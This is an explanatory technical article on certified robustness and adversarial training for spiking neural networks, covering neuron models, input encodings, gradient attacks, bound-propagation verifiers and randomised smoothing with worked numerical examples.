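# Certified robustness and regularised adversarial training for spiking neural networks

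## How spiking networks work and what a robustness claim states

A spiking neural network (SNN) is an artificial neural network whose units communicate by binary pulses, called spikes, over a series of time steps. A conventional network passes real numbers from layer to layer once per input, whereas an SNN passes zeros and ones repeatedly for the same input, and each of its units carries a stored value from one step to the next. SNNs are built mainly to save energy. Because spikes are 0 or 1, a chip can add up the weights of the inputs that fired and skip the multiplications, and most units are silent most of the time. Intel's Loihi and IBM's TrueNorth are processors of this kind. The tutorial *Training Spiking Neural Networks Using Lessons From Deep Learning* (Eshraghian, Ward and colleagues, 2021) lists uses from nerve implants to drones, mostly where power is limited.

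Small, deliberate changes to an input can make an SNN misclassify it, just as they can with a conventional network. Researchers call the altered input an adversarial example. They train networks to make such changes harder to find, but this training doesn't guarantee that none exist. They also develop proofs that, for a given input, no change within a stated limit alters the network's answer.

### The leaky integrate-and-fire neuron

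Most deep-learning work on SNNs uses the leaky integrate-and-fire (LIF) neuron. The idea dates from 1907, when Louis Lapicque ran current through the nerve of a frog's leg and concluded that a nerve cell behaves roughly like a resistor and a capacitor: charge builds up, and charge leaks away. In discrete time, and in the form that Liang, Xu and colleagues (2022) adopt in *Toward Robust Spiking Neural Network Against Adversarial Perturbation*, the neuron follows two rules:

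$$u[t] = \alpha\, u[t-1]\,(1 - s[t-1]) + \sum_j w_j x_j[t], \qquad s[t] = 1 \text{ if } u[t] \ge \theta, \text{ otherwise } 0.$$

Here $u$ is the membrane potential, the running value that the neuron stores. The leak factor $\alpha$ is the fraction of $u$ kept from one step to the next. The sum is the weighted input, $\theta$ is the threshold, and $s$ is the output spike. The factor $(1 - s[t-1])$ resets the stored potential to zero if the neuron fired at the previous step.

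Suppose a neuron has one input, a weight of 1, a threshold of 1 and a leak factor of 0.5. At each of four steps, it receives the brightness of one pixel, which is 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. Its potential is 0.6 after the first step, 0.3 + 0.6 = 0.9 after the second, and 0.45 + 0.6 = 1.05 at the third, which crosses the threshold. The neuron fires, resets to 0, and ends the fourth step at 0.6. Now suppose the pixel is slightly darker.

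| Pixel brightness | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Output spikes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.600 | 0.600 | 0.900 | 1.050 (fires) | 0.600 | 0 0 1 0 |
| 0.569 (darker by 8/255) | 0.569 | 0.853 | 0.995 | 1.066 (fires) | 0 0 0 1 |
| 0.529 (darker by 18/255) | 0.529 | 0.794 | 0.926 | 0.993 | 0 0 0 0 |

Lowering the brightness by eight grey levels out of 255 delays the spike by one step, and lowering it by eighteen removes the spike. The neuron fires only at step 3 for any brightness from 4/7 (about 0.571) to just under 2/3, and only at step 4 from 8/15 (about 0.533) to just under 4/7. Below 8/15 it stays silent. The response is therefore piecewise constant, with abrupt changes at the boundaries between these ranges. Neurons in the next layer then receive a spike late or not at all, and whether this matters depends on how close they were to their own thresholds.

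At the end of the run, the network usually predicts the class whose output neuron spiked most often, though some designs use the neuron that fired first or the one with the largest accumulated potential.

The update rule varies from paper to paper. *Certified Adversarial Robustness for Rate Encoded Spiking Neural Networks* (Mukhoty, AlQuabeh et al., 2024) subtracts the threshold from the membrane potential after a spike instead of resetting the potential to zero, and its neuron fires only when the potential is strictly above the threshold. A proof holds only for one exact update rule, so these differences matter for proofs, though they are minor when comparing accuracies.

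### Getting data into the network

The example used direct encoding, also called constant encoding, which involves no randomness. The same real-valued image goes into the first layer at every step, and the neurons in that layer produce the first spikes.

Rate encoding, also called Poisson or Bernoulli encoding, turns each pixel into random spikes whose probability equals its brightness. A pixel at 0.6 fires with probability 0.6 at each step, so its average over many steps approaches 0.6. With only four steps, the average has a standard deviation of about 0.24, nearly eight times the 8/255 change that delayed the spike above. Two runs on the same picture therefore give the network different inputs. *Rate Coding or Direct Coding* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2022) compared the two encodings on standard image sets and found that direct encoding was generally more accurate, especially with few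 time steps.

Time-to-first-spike encoding gives each pixel at most one spike, whose timing represents the pixel's brightness. Bright pixels fire early, and dark ones fire late or never. Because a pixel has only one spike, deleting it removes the pixel's information from the input.

These encodings all start from a still picture, whereas an event camera records only changes in brightness. Each pixel independently emits an event when its brightness changes enough, tagged with a time and a polarity (brighter or darker), so a static background produces no events. Silicon and simulated cochleas do something similar with the frequency channels of sound. Common test sets include N-MNIST, an event-camera version of the MNIST handwritten digits; DVS Gesture, which has eleven hand gestures under three lighting conditions; and, for speech, Spiking Heidelberg Digits, made by running recordings of spoken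 digits through a cochlea model.

An event stream includes the timing of each event, which can carry much of the meaning. Software usually sorts the events into time bins before the network receives them, producing a grid with one entry for each combination of time bin, polarity and pixel. A binary grid records whether any events fell in each entry, and an integer grid records how many. Binning discards timing finer than the bin width, and a robustness result for the network normally applies to the grid rather than the original event stream.

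### The missing derivative

Training a network requires knowing how the loss, a number measuring how wrong the output is, responds to small changes in the weights, while attacking it requires knowing how the loss responds to small changes in the input. Backpropagation computes both by multiplying derivatives backwards through the layers and, in an SNN, through the time steps too. One factor in each product is the derivative of the spike with respect to the membrane potential. *Surrogate Gradient Learning in Spiking Neural Networks* (Neftci, Mostafa and Zenke, 2019) explains that this derivative is zero everywhere except at the threshold, where it is ill defined. A single zero factor makes the whole product zero. The staircase above has the same problem, because the slope of a flat tread doesn't indicate where the next edge is.

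The usual remedy is a surrogate gradient. The forward computation stays as it was, with real binary spikes. On the way back, the programmer replaces the derivative of the step with that of a smooth function. A common choice is the arctangent surrogate, which Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness for Spiking Neural Networks*, write in the form

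$$g(x) = \frac{k}{2\left[1 + \left(\tfrac{\pi}{2} k x\right)^2\right]}, \qquad x = u - \theta,$$

where $k$ sets the sharpness. At brightness 0.6 the example neuron was 0.05 above its threshold at step 3 and 0.4 below it at step 1. With $k = 2$ the surrogate derivative is 0.98 at step 3 and 0.39 at step 1. With $k = 20$ it is 2.88 and 0.06. The sharper function is closer to the true step, but it passes almost no signal through neurons far from the threshold. The flatter one passes signal nearly everywhere and is less faithful.

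Gygax and Zenke (2024), in *Elucidating the theoretical underpinnings of surrogate gradient learning in spiking neural networks*, found that surrogate gradients have a sound basis in networks whose neurons fire at random, provided that the surrogate matches the derivative of the firing probability. They also found that surrogate gradients are generally not the gradients of any surrogate loss. Following them to increase the loss is therefore a heuristic, with no guarantee of reaching the maximum of a smooth surrogate loss.

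This seems to matter little for training, and Neftci and colleagues note that quite different surrogates have worked. It matters more for attacks, which can fail either because the network is robust or because the gradient was bad. The accuracy figure alone does not show which. Wang and colleagues used an attack that adapts the surrogate to each input and concluded that earlier work had significantly overestimated the robustness of SNNs.

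### What the attacker may change

A robustness claim is meaningful only with a stated threat model, which is the set of changes $\delta$ that the attacker is allowed to make to the input.

For images, the usual limit is on the largest change to any pixel, $\max_i |\delta_i| \le \epsilon$. This largest change is the $\ell_\infty$ norm of the perturbation $\delta$. The standard value of $\epsilon$ is 8/255. All pixels may change at once, as long as none changes by more than $\epsilon$.

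The $\ell_1$ norm limits the total change, $\sum_i |\delta_i| \le \epsilon$. With $\epsilon = 1$, the attacker can turn one pixel from black to white, or shift 255 pixels by one grey level each. The $\ell_1$ and $\ell_\infty$ limits are hard to compare. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, and changing each by 8/255 gives an $\ell_1$ total of about 96. A guarantee against a total change of 1 therefore covers very little of what an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 8/255 allows.

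The entries of a binary grid can only flip, so neither limit suits it. The natural budget is the number of flipped entries, the $\ell_0$ norm, which allows at most $k$ events to be added or removed. The set of possible changes is finite but very large. A 16-by-16 image over 16 time steps has 4,096 entries, and there are more than $10^{29}$ ways to choose ten of them.

An attacker may also keep every event at the same pixel and change only its timing. *Time Is All It Takes* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines this threat model. The attacker may shift each existing spike by a whole number of time bins, but may not add or remove spikes, or put two spikes from the same pixel and polarity in the same bin. The budget can cap the largest shift, the sum of all shifts or the number of spikes moved. The example neuron is vulnerable to this attack too. With input events of weight 0.6 at steps 1,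 2 and 3, it fires at step 3. If the last event moves to step 4, the potential over the four steps is 0.6, 0.9, 0.45 and 0.825, so the neuron doesn't fire, although it receives the same number of events.

On a binary grid, moving one event to an empty bin flips two entries, so a proof of robustness to any $2k$ flips also covers any $k$ such moves. It does not cover jitter, in which every event may shift by one bin, because this can flip thousands of entries.

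Most attacks in this literature are white-box, meaning that the attacker knows the network's weights and structure. A black-box attacker has to build the altered input on another model and hope that it also fools the target network.

### Gradient attacks and adversarial training

Within a threat model, the attacker looks for the allowed change that raises the loss most. The simplest method is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014):

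$$x' = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x), y)\big),$$

followed by clipping to the valid range of brightness. The sign is there for a reason. If the loss were a straight line near $x$, with slope $g_i$ for pixel $i$, the best use of an $\ell_\infty$ budget would be to move every pixel the full distance $\epsilon$ in its uphill direction, for a gain of $\epsilon \sum_i |g_i|$. Real losses bend. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) stresses that FGSM was built to be fast rather than optimal, and that several smaller steps do better.

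Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes those smaller steps. It computes the gradient, moves each pixel a short way $\eta$ in the direction of the sign, pulls any pixel that has strayed too far back to the edge of the allowed range, and repeats from the new point:

$$x^{(n+1)} = \Pi_\epsilon\Big(x^{(n)} + \eta \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x^{(n)}), y)\big)\Big).$$

Many versions start from a random point inside the range. *Inherent Adversarial Robustness of Deep Spiking Neural Networks* (Sharmin, Rathi and colleagues, 2020) used seven steps of 2/255 within a limit of 8/255, which is enough to reach the limit and then change direction.

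When the attack targets an SNN, each of these gradients is a surrogate. Rate encoding draws spikes at random, and this step has no useful derivative either. Mukhoty and colleagues therefore use the straight-through estimator, which treats the random draw as if it had passed the pixel value on unchanged. Binary event grids need a different procedure because their entries are 0 or 1 and cannot change by 2/255. Attacks on these grids typically score the entries by gradient and flip the highest-scoring ones, up to the budget.

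Adversarial training puts the attack inside the training loop. Its objective is a min-max problem,

$$\min_{w}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in \Delta} L\big(f_w(x+\delta),\, y\big)\Big],$$

where $w$ stands for the weights and $\Delta$ for the threat model. In practice the trainer attacks the current network on a batch of examples, updates the weights to classify the altered examples correctly, and goes on to the next batch. Regularised versions add a term to the loss that penalises some unwanted property, such as large weights or unstable membrane potentials. An early case for SNNs is the work of Bagheri, Simeone and Rajendran (2018), *Adversarial Training for Probabilistic Spiking Neural Networks*, whose two-layer network, telling two handwritten digits apart, kept 87% accuracy under ten flipped spikes, against 45% with ordinary training.

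No one can compute the inner maximum exactly for a network of useful size, so adversarial training uses whatever perturbation FGSM or PGD finds. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lipschitz Thinking* that this minimises only a lower bound on the true worst-case loss and gives no guarantee. In an SNN, a poor surrogate gradient weakens the adversarial examples used in training as well as those used in the final test.

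### Certified and empirical robustness

A certificate is a proof about one input. For a classifier $f$, an input $x$ and a radius $r$, it establishes that

$$f(x + \delta) = f(x) \quad \text{for every } \delta \text{ with } \|\delta\| \le r.$$

The proof covers only the input $x$, one norm, one radius and one model. The model includes its update rule, encoding and number of time steps, so retraining the network or rounding its weights to fit a chip calls for a new proof. The proof must also cover every perturbation within the radius. A proof that allows only ten particular events to flip is much weaker than one that allows any ten to flip.

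The example neuron is simple enough to certify by hand if we treat its spike train as the output. At brightness 0.6 it fires only at step 3, as it does at every brightness from 4/7 to just under 2/3. The nearer edge of that range is about 0.0286 away, so no change of up to 7/255 (about 0.0275) alters the output, but darkening by 8/255 (about 0.0314) does. An attacker who only tries brightening the pixel by 8/255 would accurately report that the output did not change, even though the neuron is not robust at 8/255.

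Empirical robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a network still classifies correctly under the attacks someone tried. *Is Certifying $\ell_p$ Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) points out that it guarantees accuracy against only that fixed set of attacks. Stronger attacks make it better evidence but not a proof. One altered input that changes the classification proves that the network is not robust at that input, but a failed attack doesn't show that every other attack would fail. For example, Kim and colleagues found that under FGSM and PGD their rate-encoded networks were up to about 20% more accurate than directly encoded ones. They attributed this to the spike generator, whose derivative the attack had to approximate, "making the attack ineffective". Since this explanation is about a limitation of the attack, a better attack could still succeed.

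Brau and colleagues emphasise that a certificate shows that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct, so a network that is confidently wrong can have a certificate for its wrong answer. Certified accuracy therefore counts only the test inputs that the network classifies correctly and for which a proof exists at the stated radius. A missing proof does not show that the network is weak, because the program that looks for proofs, called a verifier, may return "unknown". A complete verifier produces a counterexample whenever the network is not robust, but for conventional networks with the common ReLU activation this problem is NP-complete, which makes complete verification impractical for large models. Most verifiers therefore use looser bounds and fail to certify some robust inputs.

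Some certificates are also probabilistic. Mukhoty and colleagues certify a smoothed classifier, which averages a network's answers over all the random spike trains an image could produce. They cannot compute this average exactly, so they estimate it from a finite number of runs. Their procedure either abstains or returns a class and a radius, with a chance of at most $\alpha$ (here an error rate, not the leak) that the result is wrong. At $\alpha = 0.001$, a test set of 10,000 images could contain about ten false certificates. The guarantee applies only to the averaged classifier, not to a single run of the network.

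*Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) explains that, for the same classifier, test inputs and threat model, certified accuracy is a lower bound on the true worst-case accuracy and empirical robust accuracy is an upper bound. Suppose a network classifies 90 of 100 images correctly, 65 of those withstand every attack tried, and 40 have proofs of robustness. The true worst-case accuracy is then between 40% and 65%, and 25 images have neither a proof nor a counterexample. The attack success rate is 28% if one counts only the 90 images first classified correctly, but 35% if one counts every error among all 100, so a success rate can be interpreted only if its denominator is given.

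## Proofs that bound the membrane potential layer by layer

Bound propagation proves robustness by tracking a range of possible values for each neuron, since even a small event grid allows too many combinations of flips to test them all. It starts with the values each input may take, computes a range that must contain the value of each neuron in the first layer, and continues layer by layer to the output. If the lowest possible score of the correct class is above the highest possible score of every other class, no allowed change alters the prediction. The proof is still valid if the computed ranges are wider than the true ones, but if they are too wide, the score ranges overlap and the verifier returns "unknown".

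### Interval and linear bounds in conventional networks

The simplest version is interval bound propagation (IBP), which *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches* (2020) describes in two rules. Suppose that the inputs to a layer have midpoints $c$ and half-widths $r$. If the layer has weights $W$ and bias $b$, its outputs lie between

$$Wc + b - |W|\,r \quad\text{and}\quad Wc + b + |W|\,r,$$

where $|W|$ holds the absolute values of the weights. For an activation function that never decreases, such as ReLU, the verifier applies the function to both ends of the range. The cost grows only linearly with the number of layers, as *A Primer on Multi-Neuron Relaxation-based Adversarial Robustness Certification* (2021) notes.

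IBP takes little compute because it ignores the relations between neurons. Suppose two neurons both copy an input $x$ between 0 and 1, and the next neuron subtracts one copy from the other. The result is always 0, but IBP gives a range from −1 to 1 because it allows one copy to be 0 while the other is 1. Numerical analysts call this widening the wrapping effect. *Make Interval Bound Propagation great again* (Krukowski, Wilczak and colleagues, 2024) shows that it makes IBP bounds far too wide even in networks with purely linear activations.

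Linear relaxation keeps some of these relations. It bounds each neuron's value between two linear functions of the neuron's inputs instead of between two numbers. CROWN, a widely used method of this kind, starts at the output and substitutes these functions backwards, layer by layer, until the output's bounds are linear in the network's input. In the subtraction example, it substitutes $x$ for both copies and obtains $x - x = 0$, the exact answer.

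Only the nonlinear steps lose precision. For a ReLU whose input $z$ may be negative or positive, *Certified but Private* (2026) gives the two lines that CROWN uses as bounds. The upper line joins the two ends of the curve, and the lower line passes through the origin with slope 0 or 1. If $z$ lies between −1 and 3, the upper line is $0.75(z+1)$ and the recommended lower line is $z$.

CROWN needs a range for $z$ before it can draw these lines. Computing every such range by backward substitution is slow, so a hybrid called CROWN-IBP gets the ranges from a quick forward pass of IBP and uses backward substitution for the output. Certified training includes the resulting bounds in the loss. It trains the network on the worst-case margins between the correct class and the others, so that the weights both fit the data and make the network easier to certify.

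### Bounds for a spiking neuron

Liang and colleagues adapted CROWN-IBP to spiking networks in 2022, calling the forward pass S-IBP and the backward pass S-CROWN. A leaky integrate-and-fire neuron has three operations to bound: the weighted sum of incoming spikes, the decision to fire, and the potential it carries to the next step.

The weighted sum is the easiest step to bound. Each incoming spike is certain to occur, certain not to occur, or undetermined. S-IBP adds the weights of the spikes that are certain to occur to the bias, then adds the positive weights of undetermined spikes for the upper bound and the negative ones for the lower bound. S-CROWN needs no approximation here because the operation is linear.

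For the other two operations, let the membrane potential $u$ lie between $\underline{u}$ and $\overline{u}$, and let $\theta$ be the threshold. The bounds for both operations depend on where this range falls relative to $\theta$.

| Range of the potential | Spike $s$ | Potential left after any reset (S-IBP) | Potential left after any reset (S-CROWN) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entirely below $\theta$ | 0 | $\underline{u}$ to $\overline{u}$ | exactly $u$ |
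| Entirely at or above $\theta$ | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| On both sides of $\theta$ | 0 or 1 | $\min(0,\underline{u})$ to $\theta$ | $\underline{u}(1-s)$ to $\theta(1-s)$ |

The leak factor $\alpha$ then multiplies whatever is left.

When the spike is undetermined, S-CROWN also needs two lines to enclose the firing step, and it has two pairs to choose from:

$$0 \le s \le \frac{u-\underline{u}}{\theta-\underline{u}} \qquad\text{or}\qquad \frac{u-\theta}{\overline{u}-\theta} \le s \le 1.$$

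It uses the left-hand pair if more of the range lies below the threshold and the right-hand pair otherwise.

Liang and colleagues used a threshold of 0.25 and a leak factor of 0.25 in their experiments. With these values, a neuron whose potential lies between 0.10 and 0.30 may or may not fire. The range extends 0.15 below the threshold and only 0.05 above it, so the left-hand pair applies. The upper line is $(u-0.10)/0.15$, which rises from 0 at the bottom of the range to 1 at the threshold. The area between the two bounds is 0.13, whereas with the right-hand pair it would be 0.40.

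If the neuron fires, it resets and carries nothing forward. If it stays silent, its potential was between 0.10 and 0.25, and it carries forward a quarter of that, between 0.025 and 0.0625. S-IBP covers both outcomes with the single range [0, 0.0625]. Multiplying the separate ranges for $u$ and $1-s$ would give an upper bound of 0.075. S-IBP's bound is slightly tighter because it uses the fact that a potential above the threshold is reset.

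### How the uncertainty grows

Suppose the same neuron receives a weighted input of exactly 0.20 at the next step. Uncertainty in the carried potential still gives a range of [0.20, 0.2625], which contains the threshold, so the second spike is undetermined too. If the input stays at 0.20, S-IBP returns the same range at every later step, and after ten steps it allows all 1,024 possible spike trains. The real neuron can produce far fewer, because it can't fire twice in a row. A spike resets its potential to 0, and the next input raises it only to 0.20, which is below the threshold.

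S-CROWN recovers part of this restriction because its bounds on the carried potential contain the factor $(1-s)$. Write $s_1$ and $s_2$ for the two spikes. Backward substitution gives

$$u_2 \le 0.20 + 0.0625(1-s_1), \qquad s_2 \le \frac{u_2-0.20}{0.05} \le 1.25(1-s_1).$$

Adding $s_1$ to both sides bounds the total number of spikes by $1.25 - 0.25\,s_1$, which is at most 1.25. The number of spikes is a whole number, so the neuron fires at most once. S-IBP allows two spikes over the same two steps.

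Within one neuron, the leak and the reset limit how wide the range of possible potentials becomes. In this example, the carried range is never wider than 0.0625 as long as the potential isn't negative. The growth from layer to layer has no such cap. A potential between 0.249 and 0.251 has a range only 0.002 wide, but the resulting spike has a range from 0 to 1, whereas a ReLU's output range is never wider than its input range. Suppose a neuron in the next layer has one input that certainly fires, with weight 0.20, and three undetermined inputs with weights 0.10, 0.05 and −0.15. Its weighted sum lies between 0.05 and 0.35, so its spike is also undetermined.

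In a wide layer this can happen to nearly every neuron. If 26 of a neuron's 512 inputs (about 5%) are undetermined and their weights average 0.02 in magnitude, the range is 0.52 wide, twice the threshold. Each of these neurons then adds uncertainty to the next layer at every time step.

Because an SNN uses the same weights at every step, Liang and colleagues could train with bounds computed over fewer steps than the network would run. They tried several lengths on a convolutional MNIST network and found three steps best. With too few steps the bounds missed the network's behaviour over time, and with more they probably became too loose to be useful. Compared with an ordinary epoch, an epoch of training with the bounds took 2.6 times as long with one step, 7.7 times with three and 12.9 times with five.

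All their networks run for ten steps, however, so a successful bound over three steps doesn't certify them.

### What the method does not guarantee

The bounds inside the network are sound for any ranges that enter the first layer. However, Liang and colleagues state that in the two main settings they studied, those ranges don't cover everything an attacker may do.

For event data, the trainer picks a fraction $\epsilon$ of the entries in the grid at random and marks them as undetermined. One time step of N-MNIST has 2,312 entries, so with $\epsilon = 0.005$ about twelve may flip at each step. The proof covers every combination of flips among the chosen entries, but it doesn't apply if an attacker flips others. Liang and colleagues concede that they "cannot guarantee the robustness of a spike input under a given" $\ell_0$ limit.

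Ordinary images are rate-encoded, so a pixel fires at a given step if its brightness exceeds a random number drawn for that pixel and step. The bounds come from raising and lowering the brightness by $\epsilon/2$ and comparing both values with the same random number. For example, a pixel of brightness 0.6 with $\epsilon = 0.12$ can range from 0.54 to 0.66. If the random number is 0.3, the pixel fires at every brightness in that range, and if it is 0.8, the pixel stays silent. The spike is undetermined only when the random number falls between 0.54 and 0.66.

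The bound is valid for one set of random numbers. Each run draws new ones, and any pixel that is neither fully black nor fully white can produce any pattern of spikes. Liang and colleagues accept that they can't guarantee robustness in this case either. Mukhoty and colleagues instead certify the average answer over all draws.

Direct encoding avoids both problems. The first layer receives real numbers, each within a known distance of the original pixel, so the same bounds could give a genuine $\ell_\infty$ certificate for a network with the same number of steps. Liang and colleagues trained directly encoded MNIST networks and, during training, tracked the share of images that the bounds failed to certify, but they again compared the finished networks using attacks. In the best case, the error under attack fell from 50.3% to 20.7%, while the error on unaltered images rose from 0% to 7.3%.

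Their main results are therefore empirical. The method is certified-style training, in which bounds shape the weights and attacks measure the outcome.

### The training experiments

The main experiments used MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and the event-camera data set N-MNIST. For each, Liang and colleagues trained a network with three fully connected layers and another with two convolutional and two fully connected layers. They attacked 300 examples per data set with a white-box gradient attack from their earlier work. They set the attack strength so that roughly 20%, 30%, 40% or 50% of the examples fooled the ordinary network, then attacked the certified-style network at the same strength.

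The table shows the strongest attack on each network and, for the two Fashion-MNIST networks, also the weakest. The arrows run from ordinary to certified-style training, and each percentage is a share of all 300 examples.

| Data and network | Attack limit | Error without attack | Error under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 0.154 | 0.3% → 5.0% | 50.0% → 24.3% |
| MNIST, convolutional | 0.190 | 0.3% → 4.0% | 50.7% → 13.0% |
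| Fashion-MNIST, fully connected | 0.040 | 13.0% → 13.6% | 20.7% → 20.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST, fully connected | 0.114 | 13.3% → 13.6% | 49.7% → 38.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST, convolutional | 0.040 | 10.0% → 18.0% | 19.7% → 22.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST, convolutional | 0.100 | 10.3% → 16.7% | 52.3% → 34.3% |
| N-MNIST, fully connected | 0.0014 | 3.7% → 3.7% | 48.7% → 18.3% |
| N-MNIST, convolutional | 0.0015 | 1.3% → 4.3% | 49.0% → 12.0% |

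The convolutional MNIST network had the best result. Under the strongest attack it misclassified 39 images instead of 152, but it made eleven more mistakes on unaltered images. The N-MNIST results are nearly as good, and the fully connected network there lost no accuracy.

The results on Fashion-MNIST are much weaker. Liang and colleagues write that their training made the models harder to attack in all cases, but it slightly raised the convolutional network's error rate under the mildest attack. Their table gives the increase as 0.3%, although the two error rates beside it differ by 2.3 percentage points. The ordinary network misclassified 30 images without the attack and 59 with it, while the certified-style network misclassified 54 and 66. The attack therefore added 12 mistakes instead of 29, but the training had already added 24.

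A gap of seven images is also close to the variation from random encoding alone. Across random encodings, the ordinary fully connected network's error on unaltered Fashion-MNIST images ranged from 11.7% to 13.3%, a difference of five images.

Certified-style training is slow even for networks this small. It took 300 epochs, with $\epsilon$ rising slowly from zero over the first 250, while ordinary training took 80. Each epoch also took 7.7 times as long, so the total training time was about 29 times that of ordinary training.

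On the image sets, the method often helped most against attacks stronger than those the bounds had assumed. Liang and colleagues suggest that the bounds widen so quickly as they pass through the binary spikes that they also cover larger changes. If so, the looseness that weakens a proof acts as extra regularisation in training. They didn't test this explanation. They also didn't compare their method with adversarial training using the same amount of compute, so it isn't clear how much of the gain came from the bounds. They relied on a single type of gradient attack.

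### Whether the event-flip limit is one of principle

Liang and colleagues say they give no $\ell_0$ guarantee because the search space "cannot be bounded". That is true of the representation they chose, which gives every input entry its own range. If an attacker may flip any ten entries, each entry taken alone could be 0 or 1, so the ranges have to allow every entry to flip at once. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen (2025) make the same point about images in *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of $\ell_0$ Attacks*, where they write that the smallest box containing all few-pixel changes is the entire input space, and no useful classifier is constant over that space.

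A verifier can account for the budget by limiting the number of changes when it bounds the weighted sum. In conventional networks with pixels between 0 and 1, *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches* bounds each first-layer neuron by adding or subtracting its $k$ largest absolute weights, then applies ordinary IBP from the second layer on. The same idea should work for spikes, but what follows is an inference from the conventional case, not a published result for SNNs.

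Flipping an entry $x_j$ of a binary grid changes the weighted sum by $d_j = w_j(1-2x_j)$. This equals the weight if a spike appears and minus the weight if one disappears. With at most $k$ flips, the sum can't rise by more than the $k$ largest positive values of $d_j$, or fall by more than the $k$ most negative ones. Suppose a neuron at its first time step has these inputs:

| Weight | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.07 | −0.05 | −0.08 |
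|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spike | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Effect of a flip | −0.12 | +0.09 | +0.07 | +0.05 | −0.08 |

The weighted sum is 0.07. Any two flips can raise it to at most 0.07 + 0.09 + 0.07 = 0.23, which is below the threshold of 0.25, so the neuron certainly does not spike. If every entry could flip, the upper bound would be 0.28, and whether the neuron spikes would be undetermined.

Applying this rule to every first-layer neuron at every time step, and S-IBP after that, gives a sound bound for any $k$ flips. The bound is loose partly because the rule uses the worst flips for each neuron separately, although one attacker can't make all these choices together. The rule also allows $k$ flips at each time step, so over ten steps it allows up to $10k$. S-CROWN could correct part of this at the end because it expresses the output as a linear function of all the input spikes at all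 steps. The verifier could then subtract the $k$ most harmful terms of that function once, over the whole grid, but the ranges for the hidden neurons would still come from the looser rule.

Results from conventional networks suggest how much this might achieve. *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches* reports that small fully connected networks trained for this purpose reached certified accuracies of 96.0%, 90.8% and 86.8% on MNIST against changes to 1, 4 and 10 pixels, and 40.0%, 31.2% and 25.6% on the colour images of CIFAR-10.

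Networks that were not trained for these bounds are harder to certify. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen refined the rule to give the exact minimum and maximum of any linear function under a pixel budget, then used it alone to verify robustness to a change in one pixel. On a fully connected MNIST network, it certified 94 of the 97 images that an exact verifier had shown to be robust. It certified none of 94 images on a large convolutional MNIST network, and none on the Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks.

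More computation can verify more cases. *FocusBranch* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) divides the problem into subproblems according to where the changed pixels lie. It bounds each subproblem, divides it again if the bound fails, and passes the smallest unresolved ones to an exact solver. With five changed pixels, it verified 641 of 740 candidate cases on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, compared with 375 for the best earlier method.

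The search would be harder for an SNN. There are about $2.4 \times 10^{12}$ ways to choose five pixels from a 28-by-28 image, but more than $5 \times 10^{19}$ ways to choose five of the 23,120 entries in a ten-step N-MNIST recording. Each undetermined spike also widens the bounds more than an undetermined ReLU does. An $\ell_0$ certificate for a spiking network is possible in principle, but these difficulties probably limit it to small budgets unless the network is trained to suit the bounds.

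Nobody seems to have published such a verifier, or any other bound-propagation successor to S-CROWN for SNNs, in 2025 or 2026. Recent formal work has mostly used other methods, including constraint solvers for small sets of timing changes. *A Formal Tool for Verification of Probabilistic Spiking Neural Networks* (2026) describes research that uses model checking, in which a program explores every state that a network can reach. Researchers have used it to verify behaviours such as regular firing in single neurons and small circuits. The number of states grows exponentially with network size, so general-purpose versions of this approach have not yet been applied to networks as large as those that Liang and colleagues trained.

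## Proofs that rest on random spike encoding

Randomised smoothing proves robustness without analysing the network's internals. It runs the network on many randomly altered copies of one input and returns the class that gets the most votes. A small change to the input barely changes the distribution of random copies, so it can shift the vote only slightly. If the winning class has a large enough lead, no small change to the input can alter the result. The certified classifier is the vote over all possible random copies, and the network itself is the base classifier.

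Rate encoding already gives a spiking network random copies of an image, and the proof in smoothing depends on this randomness. The randomness was an obstacle for the bounds of the previous section, because they hold for only one draw of the random numbers.

### Gaussian noise and its cost

The standard version comes from Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. They add Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every pixel. If the winning class receives at least a share $p$ of the votes, with $p$ above one half, the vote stays the same for every change with

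$$\|\delta\|_2 < \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

The $\ell_2$ norm $\|\delta\|_2$ is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. The function $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so $\Phi^{-1}(0.95)$ is 1.645. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and 95% of the votes, the radius is 0.82.

The proof uses the worst possible base classifier. Among all classifiers that give the winning class a share $p$ around $x$, the one for which that share falls most when the image moves by $\delta$ has a flat decision boundary at right angles to $\delta$. The share falls to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \|\delta\|_2/\sigma)$, which equals one half when $\|\delta\|_2$ equals the certified radius. Every other classifier with the same $p$ keeps at least this share, so the guarantee holds for all of them. With two classes, no one can prove a larger radius from $p$ alone.

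The theorem applies to spiking networks because it assumes nothing about the base classifier. With direct encoding, one can add noise to the image once and feed the same noisy image at every step. Adding fresh noise at each of $T$ steps gives a smaller guarantee because the network receives $T$ noisy copies, and a change of size $\|\delta\|_2$ in the image has size $\sqrt{T}\,\|\delta\|_2$ across all of them, which halves the certified radius at four steps. In *RSC-SNN*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2024) add Gaussian noise to the input of a spiking network and liken rate encoding to it, but they measure the benefit with attacks.

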